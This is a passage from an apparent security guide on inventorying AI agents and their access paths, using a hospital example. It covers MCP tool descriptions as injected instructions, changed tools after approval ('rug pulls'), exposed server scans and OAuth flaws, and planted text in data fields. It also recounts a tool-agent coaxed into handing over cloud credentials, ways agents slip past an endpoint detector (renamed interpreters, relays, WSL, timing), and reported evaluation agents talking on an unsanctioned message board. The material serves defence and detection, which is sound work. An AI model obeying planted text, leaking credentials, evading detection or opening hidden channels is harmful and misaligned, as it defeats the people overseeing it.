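The hospital's scheduling supplier came up in the vendor review because it holds a token that can change appointments. The supplier also runs the tool server that connects the agent to the scheduling system, so it writes some of the text that the agent's model reads. Revoking the token would not by itself stop that text from reaching the model. To find such paths, the hospital has to identify everything the agent reads and who can write it.

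### How an agent learns its tools

Someone first gives the agent a tool server's address, either in a settings file or by installing a plugin that contains it. Until July 2026, the client and server then opened each connection with a handshake that set the protocol version. The version that Model Context Protocol (2026) released on July 28 has no handshake. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity, and the client can query what the server offers beforehand but does not have to.

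The client next requests a list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines its inputs. The agent's software puts all of this into the model's input along with the system prompt. When the model picks a tool, the client passes the call to the server, and the result comes back to the model as more text.

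Suppose the supplier describes one tool as moving an outpatient appointment to a new date. A year later, to promote its video service, the supplier adds a sentence saying that video appointments are preferable where possible. The hospital's agent may start offering patients video appointments, although nobody at the hospital has edited the system prompt or approved the change. The model receives the description in every session where the tool is available, so the description works much like a standing instruction. Anyone who can edit it can therefore instruct the agent and belongs in the inventory.

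A reviewer can get the descriptions by sending the same request the agent's client sends. The reviewer should use the agent's own credential rather than an administrator's, because a server may return different tools to callers with different permissions. The inventory should also record the server's address beside each tool, because two servers can both offer a tool called "search". According to the Model Context Protocol specification, servers' own names are not guaranteed to be unique either. Even a full set of lists will not cover everything the agent might read, since a tool's result can link to a document missing from the server's list of resources.

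Some tools carry labels called annotations, which state, for example, whether the tool only reads data or can also delete it. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive and open to outside content. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) advises treating anything that counts as external for a given tool as possibly untrusted. Annotations can help a reviewer decide which tools to examine first, but the server's owner writes them, and a client must not rely on them unless it trusts the server.

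### Tool lists that change after approval

When a committee approves a tool server, it approves the list of tools it saw that day, but the server's owner can change the list at any time. Under the current specification, a server that supports change notices should send one when the list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. A client may also keep using a stored copy of the list for a period the server sets.

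The committee may not learn about a change even if the client receives notice of it. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, reports that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. It uses the term "rug pull" for a server that changes its behavior after gaining trust.

Most changes to tool servers are not malicious. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) sorted the updates in the release histories of 515 tool servers into categories that include rewritten descriptions, new tools and removed tools. An alert for every change would therefore mostly report routine maintenance, and somebody would still have to read each one. If the hospital approved a server for moving appointments, even a well-meant update can add a tool that deletes them.

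The public registry of MCP servers can't be used to trace tool definitions, because its format has no field for them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in any of them. The registry does hold a description of each server as a whole, limited to 100 characters. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that only 3.3% of these descriptions changed within 30 days. Bharti did not observe the tool descriptions that a model reads, so the low figure is not evidence that those are stable.

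An unchanged version number is also weak evidence that a tool still behaves the same way. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began giving different responses, although every server still reported the same version as on the first day. Some of these differences may be harmless, but checking only version numbers would have missed them all.

Changes in what a tool does can matter more than changes in its wording. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two releases of the tool server of GitHub, a code-hosting service. When a request to create a repository specifies only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository, while version 1.4.0 creates a private one. A company that went back to the older version to avoid a bug could therefore publish code it meant to keep private. The tool's definition also differed between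 these releases, so comparing definitions would have caught the change. The paper also shows that other changes in behavior leave the definition untouched, and comparing definitions cannot detect those.

The hospital should save the complete tool list on the day of approval, along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. A program can then fetch the list regularly and alert someone when the fingerprint differs. Bharti recommends this method for registry descriptions, along with an occasional full check. For tools that use a powerful credential, the hospital should also repeat a few fixed requests on a test copy to see whether they still have the same effect.

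### Authorization in the current specification

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), both in the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and in the July 2026 version. An inventory entry that reads "uses MCP" therefore does not show who can call the tools.

Under Model Context Protocol, a web-based server that uses authorization should follow the OAuth process. It must check that each token was meant for that server, and it must not accept or pass on any other. A server that fetches data from a separate system will therefore usually need a second credential for that system. The inventory should list both credentials, because the server could still have access to patient appointments after the hospital revokes the agent's token.

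Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured what server owners do in practice. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for devices and services on the internet, and sent each one an MCP handshake. This left 7,973 live servers:

| How callers identify themselves | Servers | Share |
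|---|---|---|
| They don't have to | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random sample of the open servers, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One company had meant its server for internal use but had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. If the company had an inventory, it may well have listed this server as internal, and only a connection attempt from outside would have shown the error.

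Using OAuth does not guarantee that a server is secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. They could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, and nearly all of the 119 had flaws in that feature, so servers without it may have fewer flaws. The July 2026 version of MCP discourages automatic registration in this form, though it still works.

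A server may list its tools for anonymous callers without letting them use those tools. In *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that about 70% of the exposed servers it found returned their full tool list to an anonymous caller, while about 42% returned real data when the caller used a tool. A reviewer with permission to test should therefore try a listing and a harmless tool call separately, and record both results.

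### Why the internet scans disagree

Security companies have repeatedly counted tool servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Besides Censys and Wiz, they include Knostic, which sells access controls for AI tools, and Trend Micro, whose count appears in TrendAI's *MCP Security*. Cruz's *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* describes a scan by Bitsight, which scans the internet for exposed systems. All five companies sell security products, so they benefit from high counts.

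| Scan | Date | Method | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | 2025 | Over 100 search filters on Shodan, then a handshake | 1,862 servers; all 119 in a sample listed their tools without a login |
| TrendAI | Undated | Probe, not described further | 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encryption |
| Cruz | Late 2025 | Handshake at three common paths on likely addresses | Roughly 1,000 servers without authorization |
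| Censys | April 28, 2026 | Its own internet scan with an MCP probe | 12,520 services at 8,758 network addresses |
| Wiz | 2026 | Cloud environments in its own data | A server exposed in about 1 in 6 environments that use MCP |

MCP use has certainly grown, but the rise in this table from a few hundred servers to more than 12,000 does not measure that growth, because the sources counted differently. TrendAI and Cruz left out every server that requires a login, while Censys included them if they responded to its probe. Censys also counted services, and a single network address in its data hosted 177 of them. Wiz published shares without a total.

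By May 6, eight days after the count in the table, the Censys figure had risen by two thirds to over 21,000. The actual number of servers is very unlikely to have grown that fast. Censys had started collecting the data only on April 24, so most of the increase probably came from its scanner reaching servers that already existed.

Results also depend on how the scanner first contacts a server. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 random entries from the official registry and sent each server one request in the old style and one in the new. In November, 549 servers gave answers that showed which style they supported. Of these, 400 answered only the old handshake, 26 only the new request, and 123 both. A scanner that used only the new style would have missed 73% of these 549 servers.

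The opening request may also explain why two of the scans had contradictory results. Censys found that 89.4% of services used the March 2025 version of the protocol, whereas Wiz found that nearly all used the original 2024 version. In the old handshake, the client proposes a version, and a server that supports several can agree to it. Each company's result may therefore partly reflect the version its own probe requested.

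Servers also come and go between scans, but how fast is unclear. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources for tool servers because no single source found them all. He reports that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later. Wang and colleagues found much less turnover. Of the 960 registry servers that gave any response in October, 85 (9%) were unreachable a month later. Registered servers are probably more permanent than the test servers that a broad search finds, and some of Padilla's missing servers may still have been running but failed to answer the second time.

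None of these scans counts private servers. A server that runs on an employee's laptop and connects only to programs on that laptop has no network address to scan, and a server inside the hospital's network does not answer requests from outside. Even Wiz, which can see inside its customers' cloud environments, reports details only for servers exposed to the internet. The hospital's scheduling server could be missing from the table and still be the agent's most important tool. An organization that finds none of its own servers in a public scan knows only that it has no easily found public server. It still has to search staff machines and internal networks.

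Attackers run such scans too. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined two weeks of logs from one small web host that ran no AI tools. The host had received correctly formed MCP handshakes from 49 network addresses. Other requests were for the settings files in which coding assistants store server addresses and sometimes keys. A hospital that accidentally exposes a tool server should assume that strangers will find it, even if its address isn't published anywhere.

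### Content that outsiders can write

Tools also bring in text that neither the hospital nor the tool's supplier wrote. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and anyone who can send an invitation can put text into a calendar entry. Customers write support tickets, and strangers can report problems in a public code repository. Web pages can change between visits, and many let readers add comments.

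Such text is easy to overlook when it arrives through a tool that seems internal. Suppose patients who book online can type a reason for their visit. The scheduling system stores the reason with the appointment, and the scheduling tool returns both to the agent. The tool's name and description mention only appointments, yet any patient who books online can write something that the agent's model will read. The reviewer therefore has to trace each field in a tool's result back to the person who typed it.

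In AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow's agent teams, described earlier, the instructions sat in a data field that a user with few privileges could edit. An inventory of the system's connections would not have helped, because every connection involved was approved. The inventory would also have needed to list the data field and the people who could edit it.

Agents follow planted text only occasionally, but an outsider can often try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

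1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5%, the rate for the most resistant model in the public competition described earlier, 200 emails would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This probably overstates the danger to the hospital, because the competitors could see the agent's responses and because a model that resists one message will tend to resist similar ones. The formula is still useful for ranking sources of text. An inbox that accepts unlimited messages from anyone should rank above a form that each patient can submit once, even if the agent handles both the same way.

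The damage also depends on what the agent can do after reading the text. An agent that only summarizes email for one person could mislead that person. The hospital's agent can read a message and move appointments in the same session, so the entry for its mailbox should list the tools available while it reads.

### Agents that instruct other agents

Some tools are themselves agents. Wiz found servers that listed a language-model agent with command-line access as an ordinary tool, with a name and a schema like any other. Whatever the caller sends to such a tool becomes a prompt for the agent behind it. One of these servers required no login, so the model's judgment was the only safeguard. Its agent refused when Wiz's researchers asked for its cloud credentials, but handed over temporary ones when they presented the request as routine maintenance.

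If the hospital's agent calls a tool like this, everyone who can instruct that agent can also reach the second agent behind the tool. The reviewer should ask each supplier whether a language model interprets requests to any of its tools, because the schema will not show this. If one does, the second agent needs its own entries, including its credentials and tools.

Instructions can also travel back, since the first agent reads the second one's reply. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent and persists across tasks. It proposes labeling each piece of text with its source and signing it, so that a later reader can check where it came from. This would help an investigator reconstruct the route, but an agent could not tell from a valid label and signature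 whether a summary repeats something a stranger wrote.

Agents can influence each other without a direct connection. The hospital manager's AI note-taker saves its notes in a folder. If the staff agent can search that folder, it can receive instructions from the note-taker and from anyone who can send the manager a calendar invitation. Neither product's settings would show this link, because each lists only a folder, and someone has to notice that both list the same one.

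A reviewer can find such channels systematically by making two lists for each agent, one of the places where it can write and one of the places it reads. Agent a can pass text to agent b if the lists have a place in common:

Write(a) ∩ Read(b) ≠ ∅

The places include shared folders, ticket queues, spreadsheets, databases and the comment fields in patient records. The lists should show what each agent's permissions allow, because an agent can use a folder its designers never had in mind. The check also works for a single agent. If the staff agent can write to a place it later reads, text from one session can reappear in another, as happens with stored memory.

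Memory kept on a separate server needs particular care because anyone who can write to it can add text to the later sessions of any agent that uses it, without ever contacting the agent. Censys found 642 services on the public internet that offered to store memory for agents, but it did not test whether strangers could write to them.

Agents can also turn an available data store into a communication channel that nobody planned. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before.

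### Entries for the hospital agent

The hospital can now add its tools and sources of text to the inventory. Part of the result might look like this:

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | How to record the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tools' names and descriptions | Supplier's staff with access to the server | By number, from the supplier's written answer |
| Hospital's procedure pages | 40 editors | By name, from the list of editors |
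| Note-taker's folder | Note-taker, and anyone who can invite the manager to a meeting | Note-taker by name, the others as a class |
| Reason for visit in an appointment | Patients who book online | As a class |
| Discharge letters | Physicians at other hospitals | As a class |
| Messages to the agent's email address | Anyone | As a class |

The scheduling server needs one entry for its tool descriptions and another for its results, because the supplier's staff write the descriptions, while patients and clerks write much of what the tools return. The entry for the descriptions should include the saved tool list and its fingerprint. Each tool that can change something also needs its own entry naming its credential, so that a tool for moving appointments is not recorded only as "scheduling".

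The hospital can list the 40 editors because it chooses them. It can't list the physicians, since other hospitals hire them and don't report each new appointment. It could attach its whole patient register to the entry, but the register changes every day, and nobody would use it to decide whether the path should stay open. No such list could exist for the email address.

The hospital therefore cannot list individual writers once somebody outside it decides who can write, and such a list stops being useful somewhat earlier. Once the list is no longer useful, the entry should describe a class of writers instead. "External content" is too vague because it would cover both the physicians and anonymous senders. A usable description states what a person needs in order to write to the source, such as a patient account or the agent's address, and who controls that requirement. The records office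 decides which discharge letters enter the system, so the entry for them could read "any sender whose letter the records office accepts".

The reviewer can test that description by asking the records office how it checks a sender, or by sending a harmless letter from an unknown practice and seeing whether it reaches the agent's test copy. If the letter gets through, the class is larger than the entry claims, because it includes anyone who can produce a convincing letterhead. The hospital should then treat the source more like the open mailbox than like correspondence between physicians.

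## Searching for agents and connections that nobody listed

So far, the hospital has started each trace from something it already knew about, such as a platform, contract, grant or tool. It would not find a script that an analyst wrote in the spring and never mentioned.

Suppose the script runs on the analyst's laptop, sends waiting lists to a language model through an aggregator, and executes the commands that come back. An external scan misses the script because it accepts no connections. The identity system holds no grant for it, and the analyst pays the bill with a personal card. The hospital's network log may show a connection to the aggregator, but only when the laptop is in the building. A search of the laptop could find the script while it is running. The analyst might also have described it if someone had asked without threatening them.

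### What each source can see

The costs in this table are rough judgments for an organization that already has ordinary security tools.

| Source | Finds | Misses | Cost | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External scan | Endpoints and tool servers open to the internet | Anything that accepts no outside connections | Low | Almost none |
| Identity and consent logs | Apps that staff connected to work accounts | Personal accounts, many API keys, AI features inside approved software | Low | Shows which apps each person uses |
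| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | The program behind a connection, local models, laptops elsewhere | Medium | Can reveal browsing habits |
| Staff machines | Installed agents, local tool servers, scripts while they run | Cloud agents, most virtual machines, personal devices | Medium to high | High, because it can show when people work |
| Code and secrets search | Calls to models, tool-server settings, stored keys | Code kept outside the searched repositories | Medium | Low for staff, but the searchers see working keys |
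| Cloud and billing records | Hosted agents and paid use of models | Free tools and personal payments | Low | Low, except for expense claims |
| Platform administration interfaces | Agents built on approved platforms, often with an owner | Agents built elsewhere | Low | Low |
| Interviews | Purpose, owner and informal workarounds | What people forget, hide or never knew | Staff time | Depends on what happens to the answers |

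Network tools usually depend on a list of known services. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* describes a catalog of over 31,000 cloud apps, with categories for model providers and MCP servers. Microsoft's tool can't discover an app that is missing from the catalog unless a customer adds it. Even when a provider is listed, if an approved program and an analyst's script both call it, the network log shows two similar connections and doesn't identify which program made each one.

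A search can also miss agents because of its settings. The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) tells staff to filter a network dashboard for AI applications and then for MCP servers. The dashboard shows the last 24 hours by default, so a reviewer who checks it on a Tuesday without changing the period would miss an agent that runs only on Fridays.

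Platform interfaces give tidier results. Microsoft's shows administrators how many agents their organization has and prompts them to deal with those that have no owner. However, Obsidian Security points out that such interfaces list the agents people have configured, which may differ from the agents in use. The distinction is sound, although Obsidian sells a browser extension as the remedy.

A code search can similarly miss running programs whose source code has disappeared or never reached a shared repository. The open-source *agent discover scanner* therefore also monitors what is running, and its documentation mentions finding workloads with no corresponding source code.

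Billing records miss much everyday AI use. In the global study that Canale and Soulis cite for concealed AI use, 70% of employees who used AI at work relied on free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. Identity logs also miss personal accounts. Borah, who works for the agent security vendor Akto, reports in *Shadow AI Agents* (2026) that 47% of AI use in companies is on such accounts. An agent on a personal account may have no direct access to the hospital's systems, but it can still read whatever the employee has downloaded.

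### An order for the search

The hospital should start with the external scan. It is cheap and involves no staff data, and strangers are already running their own scans. The hospital should then collect exports from the agent platforms and the identity system, followed by cloud and billing records. These take days rather than months, and many of the entries include the name of someone to contact.

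Interviews should come next, before any intrusive search. By then the interviewer can ask about a particular invoice or grant, which is easier to answer than "Do you use any AI tools?" Interviews also give staff a chance to declare what they have built. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, also cited by Canale and Soulis, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. The hospital should therefore promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer, and keep that promise.

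The hospital then searches code and network logs, and checks staff machines last. Checking staff machines is the most intrusive step, so it waits until the hospital knows which questions remain open. The hospital should still do it, because a home-made agent on a laptop may leave no evidence anywhere else.

The legal work for the last step should begin in the first week. Canale and Soulis advise employers covered by the EU's data protection law to assume they need an impact assessment before putting a sensor on every laptop. In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing ways to monitor staff. A company can usually justify such a sensor by its legitimate interest in security, but a public authority cannot use that basis for its official tasks, so a public hospital may need a different one. An hourly record of who is running an agent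 also becomes a timeline of that person's work, even if nobody reads the prompts. Before the hospital starts collecting this record, it should decide how long to keep it.

If the hospital suspects somebody is misusing an agent now, it should reverse the order and start with machines and traffic, because running processes disappear and logs expire.

Whatever the order, the hospital should record the source and date of each finding. It will need to know which sources found the same agent to estimate how many agents all of them missed.

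### The behavioral-twin argument

Security products often catch unknown malware by its behavior, for instance when a document editor starts a command shell. Agents are harder to detect this way. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but so does plenty of ordinary software. When a programmer types "npm install" to add a package, for example, the computer downloads files over an encrypted connection and starts shells to run the package's installation scripts.

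Canale and Soulis turn this observation into a short argument. They split what an observer can record about a running program p into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the behavior of program p, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), means the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioral twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

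Any detection rule f that uses only behavior receives the same input for both twins, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the rule either misses a or wrongly flags b.

Ordinary automation that looks like an AI agent is easy to build. One way is to start with a script that contacts a model every five seconds and passes commands to a shell, then replace the model's address with that of a public index of Python packages. The new script has the same processes, connections and timing as the original.

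Canale and Soulis rightly call their own statement trivial. Its practical importance depends on how closely ordinary software resembles an agent. A model streams its reply in small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the stream ends. A rule based on this timing might separate most real agents from most real automation. Canale and Soulis did not test such a rule, and their argument does not rule it out. Their argument is strongest against simple rules about processes and connections, which are also the easiest for a security team to write.

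### How the detector combines evidence

Their own tool, Agent Detector, is an open-source Windows program that links behavior to identity. It runs every hour, reads information that Windows already keeps, and sends nothing over the network during a scan.

The detector scans for running programs and their open connections. Windows records only the numerical address at the other end, so the detector identifies the service by comparing the address with a catalog of 184 entries for language-model services. Some providers, including Anthropic, publish address ranges reserved for their service, and a match with one of these is reliable. Others use a content-delivery network, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. For these, the detector checks whether the computer's cache of recent name lookups shows that a program just looked up the provider's name and received that address.

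A program connected to a model could be a simple chat client, so the detector also checks whether the program, or one it started, has started a shell or an interpreter. If so, it reports a probable agent. This combination can catch the analyst's script, which has no product name or installer.

The detector also looks for evidence that exists even when an agent isn't running. It compares installed software with the signatures of 39 known tools, looks for tool-server definitions, and reads the records Windows keeps of programs that have run. It also reports any setting that redirects model requests to an unknown address, which may be a relay. The version in the study read tool-server settings only from the user's profile, so it missed those stored in project folders. A code search could find many of these.

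Each finding includes its evidence and a confidence level. A connection to a reserved address range is rated medium confidence by itself, while a connection to a shared address is rated low unless the program has also started a shell.

The detector never reads prompts or documents, and it records that an API key exists but not the key itself. Cisco's tool has similar limits, and according to Cisco's *AI Discovery*, its on-demand report leaves out full file paths, command output and file contents. The hospital should ask for limits like these from any product that searches staff machines.

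### What the test found

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. The components were AI software that could not act as an agent by itself, such as a tool server running alone. The harmless workloads were three behavioral twins, five ordinary programming tasks, and a loop of programming commands that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools.

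Most of the synthetic agents kept open a connection to a real model service and sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. They used invalid keys, so no model answered. In each trial, the program had eight seconds to settle, and the detector then scanned three times over a 24-second observation period. The researchers ran everything five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times as an administrator.

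They compared the detector with a search for known program names and with two behavioral rules. One rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other flagged any program that met the same two conditions. In the table, a program counts as flagged if it was flagged in at least three of the five ordinary-user runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Components found, of 3 |
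|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioral rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioral rule for any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". They missed an agent that used a model on the same machine and so needed no outside connection, and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Renaming an interpreter "updater.exe" got an agent past the narrower rule. On the researcher's laptop, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop.

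The detector's perfect row overstates its performance. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When it ran as an administrator, it found 11 of the 12 in most runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector twice after seeing results from the same test. An early version flagged the loop with the inherited setting, and the next version missed every agent whose provider used a shared network. Those five cases show that the corrections worked, but they are weak evidence of how the detector would handle new cases. The agents were also synthetic, and with only 12 of them, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

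Three more trials tested known weaknesses, and the detector missed all three agents. One reached its model through a relay whose address was written into the script but missing from the catalog. The behavioral rules did flag that agent, but they would also have flagged its harmless counterpart. Another agent ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. The last ran inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, whose programs do not appear in the main Windows process list.

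Timing may be a bigger problem in an ordinary office. In the trials, the detector scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while the lookup cache still held the provider's name. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis left agents connected to four providers on shared networks and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. The detector could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, although all were still open. For OpenAI, this happened within a minute in every repetition. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that opened one such connection in the morning and kept it open all day.

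### How much repeated scans help

Many real agents work in bursts. Canale and Soulis built one that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds, closed the connection after five, and started a short-lived shell for each call. They scanned it 40 times at random moments while it worked, and the detector reported it in 15 of those scans.

Repeated scans add up in the same way as the repeated attack emails described earlier. If each scan independently catches the agent with probability p, all n scans miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1/3, eight scans miss it about 4% of the time. Eight hourly scans fill a working day, so one day of scanning sounds almost sufficient. The result is sensitive to p, though:

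| Basis for p | p | Chance that eight scans all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded result | 1/3 | 4% |
| Low end of the 95% confidence interval | 0.23 | 12% |
| High end of the interval | 0.54 | 0.2% |
| Scans that also caught one of the agent's shells | 0.10 | 43% |

The last row matters for a provider on a shared network, where a connection alone supports only low confidence and the detector also needs to detect a shell. It detected one in 4 of the 40 scans.

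These figures apply only while the agent is running. If the analyst's script is running during one scan a day, the hospital needs eight days to get the benefit of eight scans.

The scans may not be independent either. In the main trials, the detector caught this same agent in three of five runs as an ordinary user and in none of the five as an administrator. The difference came from timing, not administrator rights. The scans and the agent's calls happened at nearly the same moments in every run, so repeating the trial mostly repeated the same chance timing. Across 15 runs of two versions of the detector, it caught the agent in every run where the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, and in no others. In the runs where it missed the agent, that scan began up to a second later, after the agent had closed its connection.

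An office could easily reproduce this. The detector scans two minutes after an employee logs on and then every hour. If an analyst logs on at 8:58, scans run at 9:00, 10:00 and so on. All eight scans that day will miss a script that starts at half past each hour and finishes in five minutes, and later scans will keep missing it as long as the analyst keeps the same routine. Scanning at random times would fix this particular problem.

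Scanning at random times does not help find agents that the detector cannot detect. Imagine 100 agents, of which 80 have a one-in-three chance of detection at each scan and 20 run inside the Linux environment, where the detector cannot find them. Eight scans would miss about 3 of the 80 and all of the 20, or about 23 in total. Someone who applied the formula to all 100 would expect to miss about 4.

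Continuous logging avoids most of the timing problem. Windows machines can record each new process, connection and name lookup as it happens, so even an agent that runs for five seconds is logged. The hospital would then have to store far more data about what its staff do, and the logs could still miss the agents inside the Linux environment.

### What security products now discover

Established vendors now sell tools for discovering AI agents, and many hospitals will already own some of these vendors' products. Most of the following comes from vendor documentation, which describes what a product is designed to find rather than how often it succeeds.

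Microsoft lists 23 kinds of local agent, including Claude Code and ChatGPT's desktop app, that its Defender security software can discover along with their tool-server settings. Every entry is a named product or family, so the analyst's script would not appear. The documentation covers Windows, but Microsoft announced support for both Windows and macOS in *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026). A hospital with Macs should install a listed agent on one of them and check whether Defender finds it.

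Defender's inventory also records whether an agent runs actions without asking for approval, which helps decide what to check first. Microsoft requires a Plan 2 license for the feature and says it does not raise alerts, so somebody has to look at the list. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an independent analyst's report, Miller (2026) noted in June that the feature was still in preview and described the range of agents that Defender helps protect from abuse as narrow but important.

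Other vendors say they can find agents that are not on a fixed list. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises that it can discover "known and previously unknown" agents on Windows, macOS and Linux, but its announcement includes no test results. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* argues that static lists will always miss some agents, because the next popular coding agent will not be on them the day it launches. The company's product uses a language model to pick out agents from an organization's software inventory. That should help with new products, but a script that never enters the inventory would probably still go undetected. The hospital can ask either vendor to demonstrate its product on a home-made agent and that agent's behavioral twin.

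Okta, which sells identity management, can find connections that a search of installed software would miss. Its *AI agent discovery* describes a browser plugin that records each OAuth grant as an employee approves it. The plugin could have recorded the hospital manager's approval of the AI note-taker. It works only in browsers that the organization manages, and it presumably cannot record grants approved before it was installed, so the hospital still needs to export its existing grants. Okta's *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin* warns that the first data may take two days to appear, and advises administrators to ask the employee about any suspicious grant. Okta also finds agents on builder platforms, but it relies on CrowdStrike to find those on staff machines, so a hospital that buys both products should not treat their lists of local agents as independent evidence.

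Different products count agents differently, so their totals can't simply be added together. Microsoft counts one agent for each combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code in 15 project folders is one entry, even if some of those folders connect it to different tool servers. Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery* counts each saved version of an agent on Amazon's Bedrock platform separately. A hospital could therefore report very different totals for the same agents depending on which product it bought, and neither total would count access paths.

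### Blocking agents or informing their users

Once the hospital finds an unapproved agent, it can block the program or tell the user about the policy. Agent Detector only informs the user, through a window that lists the agents it found, marks each one as approved or not, and links to the organization's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, and it reappears at the next scan if the agent is still there.

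Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this design. Blocking drives people towards channels the organization cannot see, such as personal devices. Most users mean well and may not know a policy exists. Other products can already block programs, so a detector can supply them with evidence instead.

Canale and Soulis plausibly argue that blocking agents drives their use out of sight, but they don't measure this effect. The surveys they cite show that many employees hide their use of AI, but don't compare workplaces that block agents with workplaces that don't. The employees may have had other reasons for hiding it, such as not wanting to look replaceable. Canale and Soulis also cite a model by Bello and Hastings in which bans leave almost as much risk as the baseline approach. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond to a ban, which is the point in dispute.

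An agent that becomes harder to detect can also become less dangerous. If a hospital employee switches to a personal laptop, the agent may lose its connection to the patient-records system and no longer be able to change anything there. It would be worse if the employee replaced a blocked product with a home-made script on the same work laptop, because the script would have the same permissions and leave fewer traces.

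Blocking also has practical limits. Microsoft lets administrators block OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine, and says this stops common ways of running it. The new policy can take up to eight hours to reach every machine. CrowdStrike also offers to block unauthorized types of agent, but only those it supports. Neither company claims to block every script that calls a model.

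Informing people has its own weaknesses. A notice does not stop an agent that is altering patient records. If a window returns every hour, people will soon close it without reading it. A record of acknowledgement doesn't prove that the user acknowledged the notice, because any program running under the user's account, including the agent, can write one.

The usual alternative to a notice is silent discovery. Microsoft notes in its guidance on finding AI apps that users do not notice the monitoring unless the organization blocks something. Silent discovery is useful during a trial period, when the hospital is still learning how many false alarms a tool produces. The tool should show no pop-ups during the trial, but the hospital should still tell staff beforehand that it is searching their machines, because employees cannot comply with the policy if they never hear about it.

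For most unapproved agents, the hospital should first inform the user, offer an approved alternative and set a date for a decision. If an agent can change patient records or holds a credential that could do serious damage, the hospital should block it immediately and talk to the user the same day. Deliberately retiring agents slows the compounding growth in Canale and Soulis' model, but the hospital has to find them first. People are more likely to help with that if admitting they use an agent doesn't mean losing a tool they depend on.

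The hospital could also test whether blocking an agent leads staff to use AI in ways that are harder to detect. It could block one agent in half of its departments, chosen at random, and only show a notice in the others. After three months, it would compare how many home-made agents and other AI services its searches found in each half. Those searches don't cover personal devices, so it would also need to survey staff anonymously.

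## Estimating how much the search has missed

Because the hospital noted which source found each path, it can estimate how many paths no source found. Suppose it finds 60 working access paths in its identity logs and 45 in its network logs, with 30 appearing in both. It has then found 75 different paths.

The identity logs contain 60 paths, including 30 of the 45 in the network logs, or two thirds. If they also contain two thirds of all paths, the total is 90. The two sets of logs together contain 75, so about 15 paths are missing from both. This estimate assumes independence, meaning that a path in the network logs is neither more nor less likely than any other path to be in the identity logs. Most of the method's problems come from that assumption.

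### From fish to software

Biologists call this method capture-recapture. *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a study of trout in a small Norwegian lake. The researchers caught 109 trout, clipped a fin on each and put them back. Of the 177 trout in a second catch, 57 had a clipped fin, which gives an estimate of 109 × 177 / 57, or about 338 trout in the lake.

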